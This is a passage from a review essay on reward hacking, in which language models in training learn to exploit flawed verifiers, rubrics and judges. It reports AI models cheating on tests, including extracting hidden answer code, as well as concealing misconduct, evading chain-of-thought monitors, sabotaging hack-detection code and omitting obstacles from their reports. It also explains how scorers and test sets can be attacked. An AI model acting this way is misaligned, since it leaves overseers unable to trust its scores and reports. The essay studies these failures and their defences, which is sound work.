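The rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and 8.6% depended on avoiding faults or on whether a claim was true. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should mention but not every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became 2.8 times as long and included more false claims.

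Even a perfect verifier would reveal little about faults that no criterion mentions. The strong verifier still reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

The judges who worked without a rubric were told to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. These instructions could explain part of their preference for the untrained policy, but they less easily explain the fall in factual correctness. The rise on HealthBench doesn't contradict these results, because HealthBench also uses rubrics and gives 76% of its weight to what an answer contains. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link to rubric design as a correlation. They suggest reweighting the criteria or adding negative ones, but did not test either.

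### Which errors do harm

A panel of judges only approximates real quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate quality exactly. The task is to explain the decisions of a gate, a short list of rules that allows or blocks an action by an AI agent, such as sending an email. The gate reads ten features, including the user's role, the type of data and past violations, which give 124,416 possible situations. The policy, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters. It receives a situation and the gate's decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

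The program finds every minimal sufficient reason for the decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and that stops doing so if any feature is removed from the set. Precision P is the share of the features cited in the explanation that belong to some minimal reason. Recall R is the share of the features in the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites. The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), less penalties for excess length or for stating the wrong decision.

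One explanation cited eight features, but only three mattered. It had a precision of 0.375, a recall of 1 and a true reward of 0.55. A verifier that only checks whether the cited features are sufficient gave it the maximum score, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

Arunkumar and colleagues built several flawed verifiers and measured each one's selection error and average gap before training. The selection error is how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The average gap is the verifier's score minus the true reward, so an optimistic verifier has a positive gap. They then trained the policy, which started with a true reward of 0.73, for 150 steps with each verifier. Two figures in the last column come from two runs.

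| Verifier | Selection error | Average gap | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only that cited features are sufficient | 0.21 | +0.19 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only recall | 0.19 | +0.05 | 0.69 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.45 | +0.16 | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.68, 0.65 |
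| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.35 | −0.12 | 0.64 |
| Uses a gate with one rule missing | 0.07 | −0.08 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses a language model to extract the features | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.87 |

The sufficiency and recall verifiers taught the policy to pad its explanations with extra features. In the two sufficiency runs, the number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations didn't get longer, so an overseer who monitored only length would have missed the padding. The decision-only verifier failed because almost every explanation stated the right decision and got the same score, which left the policy with no score differences to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

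The number of wrong scores a verifier gave predicted little about how well the trained policy did. A verifier that misreads each feature 5% of the time makes at least one mistake on 40% of explanations, yet the policy trained with it did almost as well as one trained with exact rewards. Verifiers that lacked a rule, merged features or used a language model also did little or no harm, because they ranked most explanations in the right order.

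### Does the direction of the errors matter more than their number?

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic errors do more harm. They define damage as the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier, and fit

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that changed the policy. The slope β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of about 2.3.

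That ratio depends heavily on u. Optimistic verifiers soon gave every attempt the same high score, which stopped many updates, so dividing by u makes their damage look larger. Without u, the slopes fitted to the same 13 runs are 0.60 for the optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for the pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. Most of the reversal comes from the decision-only verifier, whose errors were nearly all ties. But a direct comparison doesn't favour the pessimistic verifiers either. The recall verifier and the one that misreads 15% of features have the same selection error, 0.19. The policies ended at 0.69 with the recall verifier, and at 0.68 and 0.65 with the other.

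The direction of a verifier's errors determined the type of failure and what an overseer would see. On the 96 test cases, the sufficiency verifier reported a reward of 0.94, but the true reward was 0.67, which was lower than before training. The verifiers that misread features underrated their policies, so they would have made an overseer too cautious rather than too confident. Overrating a policy is worse for oversight than underrating it, even when the loss of quality is the same.

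Other researchers' results are mixed. Arunkumar and colleagues cite Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who added random errors to the marking of school maths and found that rejecting correct answers did more damage than accepting incorrect ones. They also cite Egashira and colleagues, who found that the effects of systematic errors ranged from slower training to training that collapsed, and that the overall error rate didn't predict the outcome.

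The Arunkumar team repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software, models and settings. The damage recurred every time but was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. They tested several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision and how many parameters they trained, and none accounted for it. In the repeats, optimistic verifiers also had the steeper slope, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the slopes ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The largest policy had about 4 billion parameters.

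### Bigger judges, better policies?

Two experiments kept the policy the same and changed the scorer. Both measured how much the policy improved, but not how much it exploited the scorer.

In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 hard maths problems. Language-model judges gave the rewards without access to the correct answers. They also trained some of the judges, rewarding them for matching a stronger model's labels. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on five maths competitions.

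| Judge | Judge's parameters | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with judge training | 1.7 billion | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, judge training on other models' answers | 32 billion | 40.4%, 41.1% |
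| Qwen3-32B, judge training on this policy's answers | 32 billion | 43.4% |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge should be considerably more capable than the policy. The larger judge gave the better result within the Qwen family, but size was not a reliable guide across families. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge beat an 8-billion one, and a 32-billion one slightly beat a 120-billion one. Judge training raised the larger Qwen model's marking accuracy by 10 points and barely changed the smaller one's. It improved the policy only when the judge was trained on that policy's own answers.

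The second experiment, from Gorbett and Shirazi's *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy to follow instructions. The reward was the average log-probability that another model, the verifier, gave to the policy's answer. Gorbett and Shirazi tried eight verifiers and had two frontier models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's on 805 prompts.

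The trained policy won 70.0% of comparisons with the largest verifier, which has about 4 billion parameters, and 63.0% when it served as its own verifier. A control with random weights gave 55.8%, so nearly 6 of the 20 points above 50% did not depend on a competent verifier. Win rates generally rose with the verifier's capability, though not at every step. Gorbett and Shirazi warn that long training could push the policy towards imitating the verifier's style, but they did not test this.

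### A frozen judge becomes less accurate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured their verifiers' accuracy on answers from the untrained policy, but Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, show how much a judge's accuracy can change during training. They studied Scale-RAE, a model that both creates and interprets images. The part that interprets images can also act as a judge. It is asked whether an image matches the prompt, and the score depends on how strongly it answers "yes".

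Chen and Pan tested two set-ups, one with a frozen judge and one in which the judge shared weights with the generator and so changed with each training step. They ran each set-up five times and used a panel of three outside image-rating models as the reference.

| Measure | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change on GenEval, a benchmark of matching images to prompts | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
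| Change on DPG-Bench, a second benchmark of this kind | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| Judge's accuracy at ranking a fixed set of image pairs (chance is 0.5) | stayed at 0.81 | fell to 0.63 |

In all five runs with the frozen judge, its score rose and the outside panel's score fell. The images were still clear and varied, but they no longer followed the prompt closely. In one case, a white truck turned into a van.

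The frozen judge ranked the old images as well as before, but its rank correlation with the panel on the generator's current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. Chen and Pan then retrained the judge on new images that it had labelled itself. Over five rounds, the best agreement after each update fell from 0.50 to 0.19. Their fix freezes the judge after a short warm-up and has the outside panel score 1 image in 16. They report that, on both benchmarks, this did better than having an outside judge score every image.

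Harder tasks can also reduce a scorer's accuracy. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) studied a model that scores each step of a maths solution. Its scores matched correctness fairly well on a standard test, but on harder problems it gave many correct solutions low scores. When they used its combined scores directly as the reward, the scores rose but results from an exact answer checker stayed flat.

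### Size ratio or accuracy?

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. This raised the ratio of policy size to verifier size more than fourfold, but exploitation barely differed between policies. For all three policies, the rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel. Changing the verifier had a much larger effect than changing the policy. Gao and colleagues also found that policy size had little effect when they compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

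You can't tell a verifier's accuracy from its size either. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90% of medical criteria, while Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on 62% and wrongly credited 37%. In Chen and Pan's experiment, exploitation occurred even though the judge and generator used the same model. These results suggest that a verifier's accuracy on the policy's current outputs predicts exploitation better than its size does.

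By contrast, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) that when agents were trained in simulated environments with flawed rewards, the more capable ones often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the change was abrupt. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, small policies let a car merge onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the car before it merged, which kept the other traffic fast but left that car stuck.

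The two findings are compatible if a policy must reach a certain level of ability before it can exploit a particular error. Smaller policies didn't find the highway trick. GPT-4o-mini's errors are much easier to exploit, since an answer only has to touch on the right topic or supply half of what a criterion asks for. A 7-billion-parameter policy may already be able to exploit them, in which case increasing its size to 14 or 32 billion parameters would not lead to more exploitation.

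Arunkumar and colleagues' repeat experiments contain a small example of such a threshold. With Phi-3.5-mini as the policy, the sufficiency verifier did almost no damage (0.02), but the damage rose to 0.09 after longer initial training on example explanations. Starting with a stronger Qwen3-4B made no clear difference, so greater competence didn't always lead to more damage.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested their larger policies only with the weak verifier, so the experiment that would best separate the effect of policy size from that of verifier accuracy is missing. The strong verifier's flat rate comes from a 7-billion-parameter policy alone, and the verifier's remaining errors may be too hard for a policy of that size to find. If Pan and colleagues' pattern holds for language models, a larger policy could suddenly start to exploit those errors, even though the verifier's measured accuracy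 stayed at 92%.

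## What does a score still tell an overseer after the model has learned to exploit it?

After a policy learns to exploit its scorer, a high score is much weaker evidence of good work, even if the scorer hasn't changed. Developers learn what a score means by comparing scores with more reliable judgements on a sample of outputs. If 90% of the outputs that passed were good, a pass means a 90% chance of good work only while the policy produces a similar mix of outputs. Optimisation shifts the mix towards whatever passes, including kinds of bad output that were too rare to show up in the sample.

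Wahi describes a production system in which an optimiser rewrote a prompt so that the system's explanations used vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The judge's pass rate for the explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

### How a pass loses its meaning

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an output is good once it has passed:

P(good | pass) = P(good) × P(pass | good) / P(pass)

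In this invented example, a scorer passes 90% of good outputs, 10% of ordinary failures and every output that exploits its errors. Training makes the policy produce exploits more often but doesn't change these rates.

| Good | Ordinary failures | Exploits | Pass rate | Good among passes | Information in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 60% | 35% | 5% | 62.5% | 86% | 0.37 bits |
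| 50% | 20% | 30% | 77% | 58% | 0.07 bits |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 88% | 31% | 0.001 bits |
| 10% | 5% | 85% | 94.5% | 10% | 0.003 bits |

In the third row, for example, 77 of every 100 outputs pass, of which 45 are good, 2 are ordinary failures and 30 are exploits. The pass rate rises with each row, while the share of passes that are good falls from 90% to 10%.

In the last row, a pass is weak evidence that an output is bad. The scorer passes 90% of good outputs but 95% of bad ones, because nearly all the bad ones are now exploits. About 18% of the outputs that fail are good, compared with 10% of those that pass.

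The overseer can't correct for this using the scores alone. A pass rate of 88% fits the fourth row, where 30% of outputs are good, but it also fits a policy that never exploits the scorer and writes good outputs 97.5% of the time. To tell the two apart, someone has to check a sample of the passing outputs by other means, as Mahmoud and colleagues do for newly credited criteria when they measure the exploitation rate.

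### GPT-5.6 Sol and three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

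The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

When a model cheats on a task, counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the run avoids both mistakes only if the model would have done about as well honestly on the tasks where it cheats as it does on other tasks of similar length.

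METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few runs can greatly change an estimate in that range. METR adds that its prompts and the wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats.

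METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. The new measurement was so ambiguous that METR relied mostly on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. Longer tasks should ease the shortage of data at the top of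 the range, but they don't settle how to count a run in which the model cheated.

### What each score gives away

GPT-5.6 Sol also packed exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. Honest submissions reveal something too, because every score depends on what the scorer checks. An optimiser that sees enough scores can learn what those checks are without seeing the tests.

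Statisticians have studied this leak in test sets, which researchers reuse to compare one system after another. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and researchers choose 10²⁰ systems before seeing any scores. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of independent results is far from its expected value. It implies at least a 96% chance that every system's score is within 5 percentage points of its true accuracy.

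The guarantee disappears once the choice of system depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject:

1. Fill in an answer sheet at random and submit it. It scores close to 50%.
2. If it scores below 50%, reverse every answer. The sheet now scores slightly above 50%, by about 0.4 points on average.
3. Repeat this with many random sheets.
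4. For each question, take the majority answer across the sheets.

Each corrected sheet is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any test question, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With k sheets and n questions, the expected score of the combined sheet is about Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Scores the attacker sees | Combined sheet's score on the test | Accuracy on new questions |
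|---|---|---|
| 250 | 55% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 96% | 50% |

A test that could accurately score 10²⁰ systems chosen in advance is off by 5 points once an attacker has used about 250 of its scores to build the next submission. In general, the number of adaptive scores a test can give at a given accuracy grows only in proportion to n, the number of test examples.

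Russo and Zou's bound on how much an analyst's selection can inflate a result also limits how much an attacker can inflate a score with a given amount of information about the test set. For a test with n yes/no questions, the average overstatement is at most √(I/(2n)), where I is the information, in nats, that the choice of system carries about the test set. Overstating a score by 5 points on 10,000 questions therefore takes at least 50 nats, or 72 bits. If the organiser reports only whether each submission beat a threshold, each report carries at most 1 bit, so an attacker needs at least 72 reports. Exact scores can carry up to 13.3 bits each.

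Adding noise to the answers also helps. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one record can affect a published result. They showed that, with n records, a practical method could accurately answer roughly n² adaptive questions instead of roughly n. Another of their methods can answer exponentially many, but it takes an impractical amount of computing.

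Hardt and Ullman's *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis Is Hard* (2014) shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can give valid answers to more than about n³ adaptive questions from n examples. Steinke and Ullman lowered the limit to about n² the following year. The noisy method already comes close to that limit, so an efficient method can't do much better.

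These limits apply to a determined attacker, and ordinary research has done less damage. When Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a heavily reused image benchmark, models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it but ranked in almost the same order (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images rather than years of reuse. Reinforcement learning is closer to the attack because each update depends on the latest scores. It can also do more harm, because a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors in the reward model that carry over to new prompts, whereas the random answer sheets exploit only chance features of one set of questions.

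### Models that learn to predict their evaluator

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) examined what a policy learns about its scorer before it visibly starts to cheat. They call this learned ability PRIME, and it has three components: judging whether a solution solves the task, predicting whether the proxy will accept it, and explaining how a bad solution could pass.

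Beigi and colleagues trained seven open-weight models on programming problems and used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct for the main experiments. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete suite with three loopholes. A model could return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, end the program early with Python's exit command, or tamper with a configuration file that the testing software loads. The complete test suite served as the gold reward. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold reward.

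They looked for PRIME in three places:

- **Reasoning:** two language-model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each component from 0 to 5 in the reasoning that the policy wrote while solving problems.
- **Direct questions:** the researchers showed the policy a problem and a finished solution, then asked whether the solution was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether it had a way to pass despite failing the task. The same judges rated the answers.
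- **Activations:** the researchers looked for directions in the policy's internal activity that separated high-rated from low-rated answers.

The two judges agreed on 94% of labels, and human annotators agreed with them on 92% of the examples they checked.

The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86 during training. The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the hack rate approached 0.65. Beigi and colleagues date the start of hacking from the point where the hack rate reached 25% in two evaluations in a row. The signs of PRIME appeared well before then.

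| What appeared | Step, from activations | Step, from direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the proxy accepts | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit it | 96 | 103 |
| Sustained hacking | – | 164 (from behaviour) |

The policy learned to give clear verdicts on solutions before it learned to give accurate ones, so the early date for judging correctness is weaker evidence than it seems. The judges gave high marks for a clear verdict without checking whether it was right. At step 40, the policy's reasoning still defended 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it defended 14% and described 74% as failing the task.

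### Can these probes predict exploitation?

Beigi and colleagues combined the answers to the direct questions into a PRIME score, the share of known hacks for which the policy rated at least 4 on all three components. On average, the score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

The PRIME score also predicted later hacking better than the current hack rate alone did. Among checkpoints where the policy hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a low PRIME score averaged a 5% hack rate 20 steps later, while those with a high score averaged 37%. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but had a low PRIME score reached 25%. An overseer who looked only at current hack rates would have wrongly expected this last group to hack more than the high-score group.

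About a third (32.7%) of the exploit knowledge that the direct questions brought out was missing from the policy's written reasoning. This doesn't prove that the policy was hiding anything. The questions themselves suggest that a limited evaluator might miss a fault, so the policy may have identified some loopholes only when asked.

The activation results suggest that the knowledge affects behaviour. Removing all three directions from the policy's activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed accuracy on coding questions without an evaluator (0.61 to 0.59). It also produced more ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues don't present it as a solution.

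The effect of model size fits the idea of an ability threshold. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a PRIME score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, compared with 0.62 and 48% at 7 billion and 0.78 and 65% at 14 billion. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest PRIME score of the group, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time. A model can therefore hold more information about its evaluator's weaknesses than its behaviour reveals.

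These results come from one kind of task, with loopholes that the researchers planted. An overseer also needs a gold evaluator at least once to build the set of known hacks.

### Repairing the scorer doesn't erase what the policy knows

At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, Beigi and colleagues copied the policy and continued training each copy with a different reward. They didn't tell the policy about the change.

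With two of the three loopholes closed, the policy moved to the third. Within 60 steps, hacks through that loophole made up 49% to 61% of all outputs, depending on which one was left open. The policy could explain the loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began to use it heavily.

When the researchers replaced the proxy with the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps of training on the complete tests, they restored the flawed proxy, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

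A random reward instead lowered PRIME to about 0.15, close to its level in honest models. This suggests the score doesn't simply measure time spent in training, although random rewards may also have damaged the policy's general ability to analyse code.

Improving the scorer makes later scores more trustworthy, but a model's good behaviour under the better scorer is poor evidence of how it will behave under a worse one. If a developer fixes the training tests and then deploys the model where checks are weaker, the hack rate measured before the fix may be more relevant than the latest one.

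### From exploiting tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of test may also behave worse on unrelated tasks. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic published evidence of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production and that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

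Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in tests that resembled chat conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. The chat tests had become misleading in the same way as the scorer in the Bayes example, because training had improved only the behaviour they covered.

Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to wider misconduct. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. One plausible explanation is that the model generalises from what cheating implies about its role, so if cheating breaks the rules, it learns to act like a rule-breaker in other situations too.

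Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect without reinforcement learning. For *School of Reward Hacks*, they trained models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as poems written to satisfy a crude scoring method. The models then cheated in new settings and chose less knowledgeable graders. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also gave answers about evading shutdown and establishing a dictatorship.

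Beigi and colleagues also report a possible warning sign. They asked the same policy checkpoints questions about harmful behaviour, none of which involved coding. The PRIME score, measured only on code, explained 77% of the variation in misconduct between checkpoints and began to rise about 45 steps before misconduct did. But both increase during training, and a shared cause could raise one before the other. A sharper test would be to ask the same questions of the copies trained on the complete tests, where PRIME stayed high but hacking almost stopped.

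### When a good record is ambiguous

Overseers can add a monitor to detect exploitation, but putting the monitor's score into the training reward can teach a model to hide the exploitation. Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, thinks this may already happen by accident. He argues in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that models in training have learned that evading monitors is an efficient way to earn reward.

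OpenAI tries to avoid this by not training against its models' chain of thought, as METR reports in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. If graders don't reward or punish the reasoning, the model has less to gain from making it look innocent. This can't rule out indirect effects like those in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, because rewarding the final answer also changes the reasoning that leads to it.

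METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see, because if OpenAI can detect overt cheating and concealment, it would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

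The low reward-hacking rate of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, is hard to interpret. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that when Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured reward hacking across leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% over 25 test scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But according to OpenAI documentation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

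A low measured rate of cheating may well reflect real improvement, but the true rate depends on how much cheating the test can detect. If a test catches 80% of cheating and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.8% implies a true rate of 1%. If the model has learned to hide most of its cheating and the test catches only 5%, the true rate is 16%. An overseer who sees only the 0.8% can't tell which case applies, and the detection rate can change as the model trains.

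## How can an overseer learn more than one proxy score tells?

An overseer who doubts a high score can consult other scorers, check the steps behind an output, search for bad behaviour, or try to infer the policy's objective. Each approach adds evidence that the original score lacks, but it also depends on another proxy or on assumptions about the policy, and these can be wrong too.

### Several scorers instead of one

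An overseer can score an answer with an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. These models tend to give similar scores to answers that resemble their training data and different scores to answers that don't. A wide spread in the scores can therefore be a sign that they are unreliable.

Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting from the average a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores. Suppose three models give one answer 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1. The average favours the second answer by 6 to 5. The lowest score favours the first by 5 to 1. If the penalty is a tenth of the variance, the penalised average also favours the first,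 by 5 to 4.7.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt (8.4 nats), the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, while plain averaging did overoptimise when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall in gold reward but prevented it completely only with a small KL penalty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion the same year in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in their final training, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Some exploits survived because every member made the same mistake.

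### Why shared errors limit the gain

Suppose each scorer reports the gold reward plus an error with variance v, and the errors of any two scorers have correlation c. The average of k scorers then has an error variance of

v · (c + (1 − c)/k)

Adding scorers shrinks the second term but does not change v · c. The table uses a gold reward with variance 1 and sets v to 3, so a single scorer has a correlation of 0.5 with the gold reward. If everything is normally distributed, each correlation in the table is also the share of a perfect scorer's gain that best-of-n achieves.

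| Scorers averaged | Independent errors (c = 0) | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

At c = 0.5, an unlimited number of scorers is only as good as two independent ones.

Requiring unanimity has the same limit. Suppose three verifiers each pass 10% of bad outputs. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of bad outputs get past all three. If half of each verifier's mistakes are common to all three, about 5% get past. Training then pushes the policy towards those outputs, and the verifiers don't disagree about them. A policy that serves as its own monitor is an extreme case, since the monitor shares all of the policy's misjudgements.

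Reward models in an ensemble can share errors because they often learn from the same raters and start from the same language model. If raters favour a confident tone, every model in the ensemble learns to favour it too. By the data-processing inequality, an ensemble can't extract more information about people's wishes from a set of comparisons than the comparisons contain.

The experiments above understate this problem. In Coste and colleagues' set-up, a gold reward model both wrote the training labels and judged the results, so the labels could contain random noise but not the biases that human raters share. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that a single reward model with three output layers protected a 1.3-billion-parameter policy about as well as three complete reward models. This saves computation, but because the three outputs share almost all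 of their parameters, it also suggests that the separate models weren't providing much independent evidence.

An overseer therefore learns more from a different kind of evidence than from another copy of the same scorer. A test suite and a language-model judge probably share fewer blind spots than two judges trained on the same comparisons. If the overseer has gold scores for a sample, it can measure the correlation c, but the sample has to come from the policy's current outputs, because optimisation favours outputs that the scorers get wrong together.

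### Compressing what the scorer sees

Another approach tries to stop a reward model from learning irrelevant features in the first place. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend a method called InfoRM that they introduced in 2024. It uses an information bottleneck, which makes a model compress its input while keeping what it needs for a prediction. If X is a pair of answers, Y is the rater's choice and T is the model's compressed representation of the answers, InfoRM tries to maximise

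I(T; Y) − β · I(X; T | Y)

The first term rewards information about the rater's choice, and the second, weighted by the constant β, penalises everything else that T retains about the answers.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a language model, so InfoRM optimises a bound. For each answer, the model produces a mean m and a standard deviation s for every dimension of T, and draws a random value from that normal distribution. A small network turns the values into a score. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus β times the KL divergence between T's distribution and a standard normal one. For one dimension the divergence is

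½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

A dimension that ignores the answer has m = 0 and s = 1, so its penalty is zero. A dimension that encodes a feature by moving to m = 2 with s = 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3 nats. If β is 0.1, encoding the feature is worthwhile only if it lowers the Bradley–Terry loss by more than 0.23 per answer.

Miao and colleagues trained policies with InfoRM and with other scorers, then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' answers. The table shows InfoRM's wins, ties and losses on two sets of prompts, with Llama2-7B as the policy.

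| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59 / 28 / 14% | 64 / 29 / 8% |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 64 / 26 / 10% | 35 / 37 / 28% |
| Ensemble, average score | 49 / 36 / 15% | 54 / 34 / 12% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 44 / 38 / 18% | 49 / 35 / 16% |

InfoRM clearly beat the ensembles, but its lead over an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty was small on harmlessness. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, it won 30% of those comparisons and lost 38%. GPT-4 is also a proxy, so these win rates don't rule out errors that GPT-4 shares with the reward models.

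### Exploits as outliers

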